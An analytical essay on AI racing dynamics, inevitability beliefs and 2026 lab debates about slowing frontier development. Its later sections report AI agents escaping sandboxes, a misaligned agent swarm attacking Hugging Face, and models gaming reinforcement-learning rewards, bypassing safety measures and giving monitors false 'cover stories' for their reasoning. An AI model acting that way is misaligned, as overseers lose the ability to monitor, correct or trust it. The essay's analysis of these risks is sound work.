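Anthropic also warned that safety research must not speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what releasing Claude would do except intensify an arms race, and suggested that if the aim was to pay for research, the company should say so. Another noted that Claude's first limited release came about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, went bankrupt, and a month before Google invested $300 million. A company needs money to keep training frontier models, so one that plans to study them easily ends up selling them.

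A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on its premises. Suppose a careful company would have a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it built transformative AI first, and any rival would have a 20% chance. If the company stays out of the race, a rival will certainly build it, so the chance of disaster is 20%. If the company joins the race, it has a 30% chance of finishing first, which lowers the overall chance of disaster to 17% (0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20%), so it should join.

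But a new competitor may make the others hurry. If they drop enough safety work to raise their own risk from 20% to 25%, the overall risk with the company in the race is 20.5%, so it should have stayed out. The company's work may also bring transformative AI forward. If it does so by eighteen months, and each extra year would have let researchers cut the risk by two percentage points, the lost time cancels the three-point reduction from joining.

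The conclusion also depends on transformative AI being close to inevitable. If staying out gave a 15% chance that nobody would ever build it, the risk from staying out would be 17% (0.85 × 20%), the same as from joining. This comparison leaves out the benefits of AI, which would be lost if nobody built it.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Supporters of racing usually assume that each side does better by racing whatever the other does. For example, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, opposed a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba. Alibaba's chief executive had announced a roadmap towards superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Somebody at Alibaba could defend that budget by pointing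 to OpenAI's. Each side would then be citing the other's spending as proof that the race was unavoidable, though its own plans had helped to cause that spending.

The replaceability argument is most convincing when many people could build the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many actors decides the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. But most of those programmes could probably never have afforded a frontier training run. When only a few companies can afford one, each makes more difference by dropping out.

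The belief that transformative AI is inevitable helped lead to the founding of Anthropic and its safety research, but it also gives every developer a reason not to refuse to build the technology. The same reasoning can affect smaller decisions. An engineer who accepts that a rival would build the model anyway may also accept that a rival would release it without another month of testing. Some safety frameworks already allow exceptions based on what competitors do.

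### A race that somebody has to win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a mathematical model of how a race between teams to build AI affects safety. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

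Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team has two options:

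- It can stay behind. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, so this is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. This is worth almost *s* − Δ.

Overtaking is better if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without being overtaken, so:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

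With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader chose a safety of 0.4 instead, the second team could stay behind for an expected payoff of 0.2, or overtake with a safety of just under 0.3 for an expected payoff of almost 0.3, so it would overtake. If enmity fell to 0.2, the leader could raise its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall to 50%. At an enmity of 0.1, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

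#### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues then varied the number of teams, *n*, and drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. They compared three situations: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's.

In the first case, if a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. The cut also raises the risk of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), so every team chooses that level of safety, or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

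The table uses their formulas to give the chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and µ is 2.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this model, having more teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does having information. Teams that know nothing are always the safest, partly because they can't tell when a race is close enough to make cutting corners worthwhile.

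Making capabilities public can, however, lower the chance of disaster. With two teams, and enmity and µ both at 0.5, the chance is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own. Extra teams can also help when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 6, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that situation and a weak team seldom beats four others.

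The model by Armstrong and colleagues shows how competition can reduce safety even when every team wants to avoid a disaster. But no team in the model can choose not to build the AI. If every team chose complete safety, one of them would still win and the AI would arrive. The researchers assumed inevitability to study its effects, so their result is not evidence for it.

### Races that can stop

In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew all his competitors would pause too. He said, "I think so." Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two companies that can stop.

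Each of the two companies advances at a steady speed until it stops for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading company is, and that risk ends when both have stopped. A company that stops keeps earning money from what it has already built, but a disaster would permanently end both companies' profits.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how much risk they will take. Suppose another month of development would raise a company's profits by 3% if its rival stood still. If that month carries a 2% chance of disaster, the company may continue. Once the chance reaches 4%, it would rather stop, and it knows its rival will see this and stop too. Neither continues past the point where the chance of disaster equals the percentage gain in profits.

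The outcome gets much worse if companies are too slow to learn that a rival has stopped. A company that stops then gains little safety, because its rival keeps going in the meantime, and both may race until disaster comes.

Trust has a similar effect. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each company would rather stop if the other did, but suspects that the other would never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither company can do better by changing only its own) ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the companies may stop immediately or race until disaster. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

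In this model, believing that AI development is inevitable can help make it so. A manager who says that rivals will never stop is expressing low trust. If the managers of both companies think this way, neither company stops, even though both wanted to. An inspector who could confirm that a rival had halted its training might therefore do more for safety than further appeals to responsibility.

This is almost the reverse of Armstrong and colleagues' warning that knowing how capable a rival is can encourage a company to cut corners. Here, the company learns that its rival has stopped, which can make it safe to stop too. With intermediate trust, however, faster detection can at first tempt each company to wait for the other to stop, although very fast detection solves this problem.

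The two companies in this model care only about their profits, and their losses are the same whether or not the disaster kills people. They may therefore go further than the public would want, even when both stop on time. They also stop permanently, which is more convincing than OpenAI's pauses of a few weeks.

Roussel and colleagues apply similar reasoning to two states, each of which can race or pause. They assume that a racing state accepts a 15% chance of catastrophe if it wins. They count a safe win as worth 1 and measure the cost of losing control in the same units. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds:

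- If losing control would cost more than about 1.6, each state does better by pausing, provided that the other pauses.
- If it would cost more than about 8.9, each does better by pausing even if the other races.

Between the two thresholds, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and the outcome depends on whether the states trust each other. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that races is then less likely to win.

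A government that thought superintelligence could kill everyone would probably put the cost well above 8.9. But it isn't clear that governments think this, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. The paper by Roussel and colleagues is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

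The model's formulas also keep part of the old assumption, because when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win, but safely. The model therefore usefully shows that a state can have a selfish reason to slow down and take every precaution, but it does not show that a state would be willing to live without superintelligence.

The newer models' results match those of Armstrong and colleagues on one point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showing that when more companies share the same total resources, the industry puts a larger share of those resources into speed. A company that enters the race because it thinks the race is unavoidable adds to this problem.

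#### People playing the race

Real people may not follow any of these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose in each round between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's chance of a setback if that player won or tied. That chance could rise to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the experiment. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each extra round had a one in five chance of being the last.

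Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher. But they found no difference between the 60% and 90% versions, and people often chose Unsafe even in the 90% version. People's willingness to take risks in a separate test didn't predict their choices either.

The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high in the most detailed analyses. Those who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for this second pattern is weaker, since it was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

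These comparisons were not planned in advance, so the experiment should be repeated before anyone relies on them. In the experiment, a setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while a disaster caused by one AI company could hurt everyone. The players, like Armstrong's teams, also had no way to call off the race. Still, the results suggest that a developer's staff may respond more to a rival's latest shortcut than to an estimate of the danger.

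### What people do when they think something is certain

People who aren't racing anybody can also lose interest in precautions. Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues tested this in *Fatalism, beliefs, and behaviors during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022), a study of 3,610 people in the United States and Britain. They showed some participants experts' highest estimate of how infectious the virus was, showed others the lowest, and gave a control group neither. People who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to take precautions. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a later study of opinion in China, reports that Akesson and colleagues also found fatalistic people to be less hopeful and optimistic.

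This reaction can make sense for a small precaution. Suppose you will meet ten people this week, and each has a 5% chance of infecting you. Your total risk is about 40%, and cancelling one meeting cuts it by about three percentage points. If each person instead has a 50% chance of infecting you, your total risk is about 99.9%, and cancelling one meeting cuts it by only about 0.1 percentage points. But cancelling all ten meetings removes the whole 99.9% risk, compared with 40% in the first case, so staying at home is worth far more.

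A developer that expects its models to find many ways out of a sandbox is in a similar position. It gains little by blocking one of them, but a great deal by disconnecting the training environment from the internet, as OpenAI did in October. The developer would be wrong to conclude that all precautions are useless because one small precaution is.

The COVID-19 study is limited evidence about AI. It measured what people said they were willing to do, which doesn't always match what they do. Participants also learned how infectious the virus was, rather than whether the pandemic was inevitable, which they already knew.

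Another experiment came closer to testing the inevitability claim. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* describes how Hayes and Clerk showed some Americans a message arguing that the pandemic was unstoppable and that efforts to limit it might do more harm than good. This message made them more fatalistic, while an optimistic message about the effectiveness of people's efforts made others less fatalistic. More fatalistic people were also less inclined to support efforts to limit the pandemic. But someone could believe that a pandemic is unstoppable and still wear a mask. Because the pessimistic message also argued that such efforts might do more harm than good, the experiment can't show how people would have reacted to the inevitability claim alone.

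#### Earthquakes

Earthquakes separate the two beliefs better. Everyone accepts that earthquakes are inevitable, so the question is whether people still prepare for them.

People often don't prepare for earthquakes. *The Effect of Increased Earthquake Knowledge on Perceived Preventability of Earthquake Damage* (Hurnen and McClure, 1997) cites a 1974 survey in which 37% of San Francisco residents had done nothing to prepare. It also cites a 1986 study by Turner, Nigg and Paz, which found that fatalistic people were less likely to prepare or to respond to warnings. People seem to reason that because nobody can control an earthquake, nobody can control the damage either.

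Hurnen and McClure tried to correct this. They asked residents of a suburb of Wellington, New Zealand, fifteen questions about how buildings survive earthquakes, then went through the answers with each person and explained the mistakes. The 96 people who completed the session rated how likely it was that something could have been done to prevent the damage and deaths in recent earthquakes. Their average rating rose from 3.4 out of 5 before the session to 4.0 afterwards. A similar rating for damage to buildings rose from 2.7 to 3.5.

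However, people who thought damage was preventable had not prepared any more than the others. People who knew more about earthquakes had prepared more, but the correlation was weak (0.21). Hurnen and McClure suggest that some people may have thought preparation was the government's job. They measured preparation only before the session, so the study doesn't show whether the explanation changed what people did. It does show that an explanation can change fatalistic beliefs, at least briefly, though there was no comparison group and some participants may have raised their ratings because a researcher had just explained why they should.

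The way people describe a disaster can also affect how fatalistic others are about it. *The effects of media descriptions on judgements about earthquakes* reports that when news stories described damage to particular buildings, 160 students tended to blame something controllable, such as the design. Stories about general destruction led to more fatalistic judgements. So a report that an AI agent escaped because two sandboxes shared a server is likely to be better for morale, and more useful to engineers, than a report that gives only the news of another escape.

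*Are two earthquakes better than one?* compared three New Zealand cities after two series of earthquakes. People had prepared more in Wellington and Christchurch, where fatalism was lowest, than in Palmerston North. But Palmerston North was far from both series, so its residents may have prepared less only because they had felt less danger.

#### Learning to like it

People may also come to approve of what they can't avoid. In a study of 76 students, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012, *Reactance Versus Rationalization*) told some that their government would definitely lower city speed limits. They told others that the limits would probably fall, but only if most officials voted for the change. Compared with students who were told of no plan, the first group viewed lower limits more favourably and the second group less favourably. Both effects were strong among students who drove a lot and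 negligible among those who rarely drove.

A second study, of 258 Americans, used a ban on phoning while driving. People cared less about being able to phone when they thought the ban was certain to apply to them, and more when there was even a small chance that it would fail. A ban in India had neither effect, which suggests that people were adjusting their feelings to a rule they would have to live with.

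Laurin (2008) found in four experiments that people defended a social system more when it seemed harder to leave or less likely to change. Her later fieldwork, *Inaugurating Rationalization*, suggests that the effect grows when an expected change becomes real. San Franciscans, for example, rationalised a ban on plastic water bottles more once it took effect. Laurin said in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect* that people immediately start to find ways to feel better about what has happened.

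If people respond to AI the same way, telling them it is certain to arrive will make them like the idea more and resist it less. Telling them they have even a small chance of stopping it could do the opposite. Companies that want to build transformative AI would then benefit from calling it inevitable, whether or not that is why they say it.

But governments impose speed limits on drivers, while AI researchers are building the thing they say is inevitable. These studies also measured people's attitudes, not their work. An engineer who has come to like the prospect of AGI might see less need for safeguards, or might try harder to make sure it goes well. The psychology is therefore a stronger reason to expect less resistance to building AI than to expect less safety work.

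### Carrying on without much hope

In these studies, people who saw little point in precautions tended to take fewer of them. However, some of the most pessimistic people in AI safety have kept working.

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post called "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. Although the post appeared on April Fools' Day, most of the argument reads as serious. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail to align superintelligence, and proposed that people instead try to die with more dignity, which they would earn by improving humanity's chances, however small.

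He proposed measuring dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so that doubling the odds earns one point. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one point, and so does raising it from 33% to 50%, because the odds go from about 1:2 to 1:1. This gives a pessimist a reason to keep working, since a tiny improvement to a tiny chance counts as much as a large improvement to a good one. It would be a poor way to allocate money, though, because a project that adds 0.1 percentage points to humanity's chance of survival can score the same as one that adds about 17.

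In the post, Yudkowsky also warned people not to adopt comforting assumptions just because their plans would fail without them, and not to do unethical things because they believed nothing else could work.

In early 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it didn't expect alignment research to succeed in time. It wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Someone who thinks AI's arrival is inevitable should move effort from prevention to preparation. MIRI did the opposite because it was pessimistic about preparation but still thought people could prevent the arrival.

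In August 2025 The Atlantic published a report by Matteo Wong on safety advocates who were becoming gloomier. Soares, who ran MIRI, told Wong he wasn't saving for retirement because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, expected everything to be automated by the time he could use a pension, if people still existed. Soares had evidently not given up on changing the outcome, because the following month he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and began a publicity campaign for an international ban.

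These cases show that a person can expect disaster and still work hard to avoid it, but not how common this is. Journalists interview people who run organisations and write books, and people who lost hope and left the field are much harder to find. Expecting disaster could also affect newcomers differently from people who have spent twenty years on the problem.

### Preparing because it is coming

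Expecting transformative AI can also be why people prepare for it at all. In its 2023 account, Anthropic said it might have preferred slower progress, but that people had to "prepare for the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". It planned for three possibilities. If safety was easy, its work would mostly speed up AI's benefits. If safety was hard but achievable, Anthropic would look for methods that worked and share them. If safety was nearly impossible, the company would gather the evidence and warn others, so that the world could stop dangerous systems from being built.

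Anthropic's founding view differs from a simple belief in inevitability because it allows that AI development might have to be halted. A company can't sensibly plan to help halt development if it is sure that nobody can. The more firmly its leaders believe that AI will come whatever anyone does, the less reason they have to prepare for a case where stopping is the only safe choice.

Repeated warnings can work outside AI too. Hurnen and McClure describe a 1990 study in which Mulilis and Lippa issued earthquake warnings over five months and got people to prepare more. The effect of a warning probably depends on whether it comes with something useful to do. A person who hears only that a large earthquake is coming may despair, while one who also hears that a strap will stop the water heater from falling may buy a strap.

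Developers' spending would be the best evidence of whether a belief in inevitability raises or lowers their safety effort, but few figures are public. Those that are, such as the computing power OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and its later estimate for monitoring, measure different things. Anthropic withheld from METR how it divides its spending between safety and capability. None of the public figures shows how spending changed after a company's leaders became more certain that transformative AI was coming.

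A useful record would include both the amount spent on safety each year and its share of the total. Suppose a developer uses 20 of its 100 units of computing power for safety research, and a year later uses 30 of 300. The developer could truthfully say it had increased its safety research by half, even though safety's share had fallen from 20% to 10% and the computing power for everything else had grown from 80 units to 270. If safety research has to keep pace with more capable models, the share matters more.

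## What people inside the laboratories argue

Developers publish little about how they divide their spending, but in the second half of 2026 many of their staff and executives said publicly what they thought the companies should do. Some signed their names, and others spoke to reporters anonymously. An unnamed employee can speak more freely than an executive, but readers can't tell how senior the person is or how many colleagues agree.

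### Keep building and strengthen the safeguards

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's official position on 9 September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI would keep building more capable models, but would slow or stop any system it couldn't sufficiently safeguard. It wouldn't pursue fully autonomous recursive self-improvement until it could do so safely, but it wanted AI researchers that work under human supervision, so that each generation of AI could help make the next one safer and easier to control.

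Lehane argues for staying at the frontier partly because it helps defenders. He cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, on the "defenders window", a limited period in which people can use the best AI to repair critical systems before attackers have anything similar. A hospital that gets help from a frontier model this year can fix its software before a criminal downloads an equally good model next year. But every more capable model can find flaws that the last one missed, so continued advances also give the hospital more to repair.

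In August, four weeks before Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic sounded more confident than OpenAI. Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was delaying Astra at the time, which Axios thought reversed the two companies' usual roles.

Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, disagreed with him. In mid-September he implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). On this view, each company can hold back a model on its own when it finds a problem. That works for a fault in one company's product, but less well if the danger comes from the pace of the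 whole industry, because a company that waits has no control over the others.

Zuckerberg has also asked all developers, including Meta, to use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to pursue recursive self-improvement, as his colleague Alexandr Wang wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). This could slow AI research without a pause, but a developer whose computing power was growing fast could limit research to a small share of it and still do more every year.

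#### Leading by example

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei gave the fullest argument for staying at the frontier, although he also wants frontier development to slow down. He thinks a careful company can start a "race to the top", in which its competitors copy its safety practices. When new recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

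The leading company has the most influence of this kind, but Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz bases his objection on that admission in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), where he writes that Anthropic draws other companies into the race to superintelligence as well as the race to the top, and that its own safety practices are still "woefully inadequate". He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still influence its rivals, though less strongly.

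The case for leading depends on how much influence a laboratory gains by being first and how much its lead speeds up AI development, and Amodei doesn't measure either. Competition for recruits probably also spreads some practices better than others. A rival can attract good staff by publishing more safety research, which costs little, but it has to give up revenue to copy a four-month delay.

### Slow down to gain time

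*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed in July, asked for help building the tools for a slowdown but did not yet call for one. Two much more senior people went further in September. Pachocki wrote on 6 September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

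In November Pachocki suggested coordinating a slowdown using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a language model is about the next word of a text. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Developers already use this measure in training, so companies could in principle agree not to go below a certain figure until they had better safeguards. Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

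A limit on perplexity would need careful rules, because perplexity depends on which text the model reads and how the developer splits it into words. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at mathematics or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

#### Why Amodei changed his mind about slowing

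In January Amodei had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. But on 12 September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Two developments had convinced him. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown what a large group of misaligned agents could do together. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

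He also said he hadn't supported slowing down in 2023 because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study. He thought that if companies spent "even an extra year or two" on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

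His plan has three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult for competitors, so they would need government support.
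3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed frontier AI development needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment, and that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had already said in January that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined.

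The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had rejected the idea a few days before Amodei's essay. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," he said, as Axios reported, and he thought nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Amodei's own figures make this a serious objection. He puts the leading American companies' lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If those companies slowed by a year or two and China didn't, they would lose their lead before the slowdown ended. The plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or export controls that slow Chinese developers by about as much.

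#### What the companies have carried out

By Amodei's account, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by the end of November. It had also put off pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest. Pretraining is the long, expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge collection of data. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on safety, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were moving, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said Anthropic would wait longer if its security wasn't good enough by January.

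Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research that makes future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. Amodei wants US law to make every frontier developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The bill he proposes would also require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block a model that presented an unacceptable risk.

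In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures below are medians from a model whose results he calls very uncertain.

| Measure | Status on 1 December | Lifland's estimate of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Putting off pretraining by six weeks | Under way at Anthropic | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
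| 14-day wait | Adopted by Anthropic as an experiment | Full automation of AI research comes 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work 4 weeks later, if the wait continues throughout |
| 60-to-90-day wait | Proposed as a law | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |

The first estimate is surprisingly small because Anthropic's other research continues while the pretraining run waits. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments continue but expects them to make up for only part of the lost time.

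Amodei wanted the six weeks mainly to protect the model from thieves and improve its alignment, so it would be unfair to judge them only by the delay. If the reassigned engineers do both, a short delay may have been enough. But none of the measures in the table comes close to the extra year or two he hoped for in September.

Outsiders also have trouble confirming the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software commentator, points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the share prospectus it filed on 26 October, which warned investors that safety measures could slow it relative to competitors. The commentator accepts that Anthropic did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He doubts that the delay hurt the company much, since it kept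 releasing products throughout the autumn. The embedded evaluators could settle this if Anthropic let them see its training schedule and report what they found.

A few hours after Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI can surpass people, with safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The proposal is still an offer to negotiate, and OpenAI has not accepted such a limit on its own.

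Lifland's own preference is much stricter. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind.

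### Leaving the race

On 8 September, between Pachocki's essay and Amodei's, Jacob Coxon, 27, announced his resignation from Anthropic after three years of pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote in a note quoted by DNA India. He said the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and denied that this was a marketing stunt. In his experience, senior people soften their language for the press and express the same fear in private.

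Coxon then tried to explain why people who believe this go on building. He thought many at OpenAI hadn't "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he thought, understood the stakes but believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first, despite the risk (quoted in TheWrap). This is the replaceability argument, but it is a former colleague's account of other people's motives, which is weaker evidence than a statement from the people themselves.

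One of those people, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "Jacob is correct here" and that he and his colleagues really do believe AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that they were not clearly on track to have one.

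Hubinger's post is less alarming than some summaries of it. He considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. He was also writing about the next ten years, to 2036, whereas Coxon was writing about the rest of this decade, which ends in about three years. But Hubinger is responsible for much of the relevant research, and he admitted that a central part of Anthropic's preparation doesn't exist yet.

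Amodei wrote in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This doesn't contradict Hubinger, because safe AI could be possible before anyone knows how to build it. But Amodei doesn't say what would change his mind, and a company could go for years without a plan and still say that one was possible. The promise would be much stronger if Anthropic named a result that would lead it to stop, such as models that keep hiding misbehaviour after a certain amount of corrective training.

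Other people left in 2026, but counting them all as protesters against the race would overstate how many insiders have joined Coxon. Mrinank Sharma, who built Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned in February and gave up the field. He warned that the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, not only AI. Chloe Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left abruptly in July, and TheWrap did not report a reason.

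The usual objection to resigning is that it leaves the work to people who worry less. One pretraining researcher is probably easy to replace, so Coxon's departure may not have slowed anything. But it did attract attention, and at least three members of Congress shared his warning and called for more oversight, although one of them, Greg Casar, had already introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. An employee who stays can still speak as frankly as Hubinger did if the employer tolerates it, and Hubinger's post is some evidence that Anthropic does.

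### Models that staff fear to release

The debate became more urgent on 24 November, when Axios published Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. More than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies told her that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models were safe to sell. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

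The sources gave two technical reasons. As models get more capable, they get better at cheating to earn high scores in reinforcement learning, including by bypassing safety measures. They are also writing down less of their reasoning, and the sources said the most advanced models have sometimes hidden it completely or produced a false "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. If this continues, developers could be unable to tell what a model is doing even by reading all the reasoning it writes down.

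These sources were all anonymous, as IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted. Their phrase "many employees" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of them. Some of what they described has support on the record. OpenAI's own report on Hugging Face traced cheating to rewards in training, and Pachocki has said under his name that the chain of thought is becoming less reliable. There is no such evidence for how many employees have lost confidence. An anonymous survey of the whole staff, run by outsiders, could provide that evidence.

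OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model unreleased doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models at its own expense. Neither company denied in its reply that staff are worried. By 3 December OpenAI had nevertheless released another frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it more intelligent but in many ways less useful.

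Anthropic's reply also counts against a solution Mills' sources were discussing, which was to stop releasing frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Withholding the models would keep them away from criminals, but it would do nothing about a model that acts on its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not commercially available. Staff could also keep using an unreleased model to build its successor, so progress would appear to the public to have stopped while recursive self-improvement continued.

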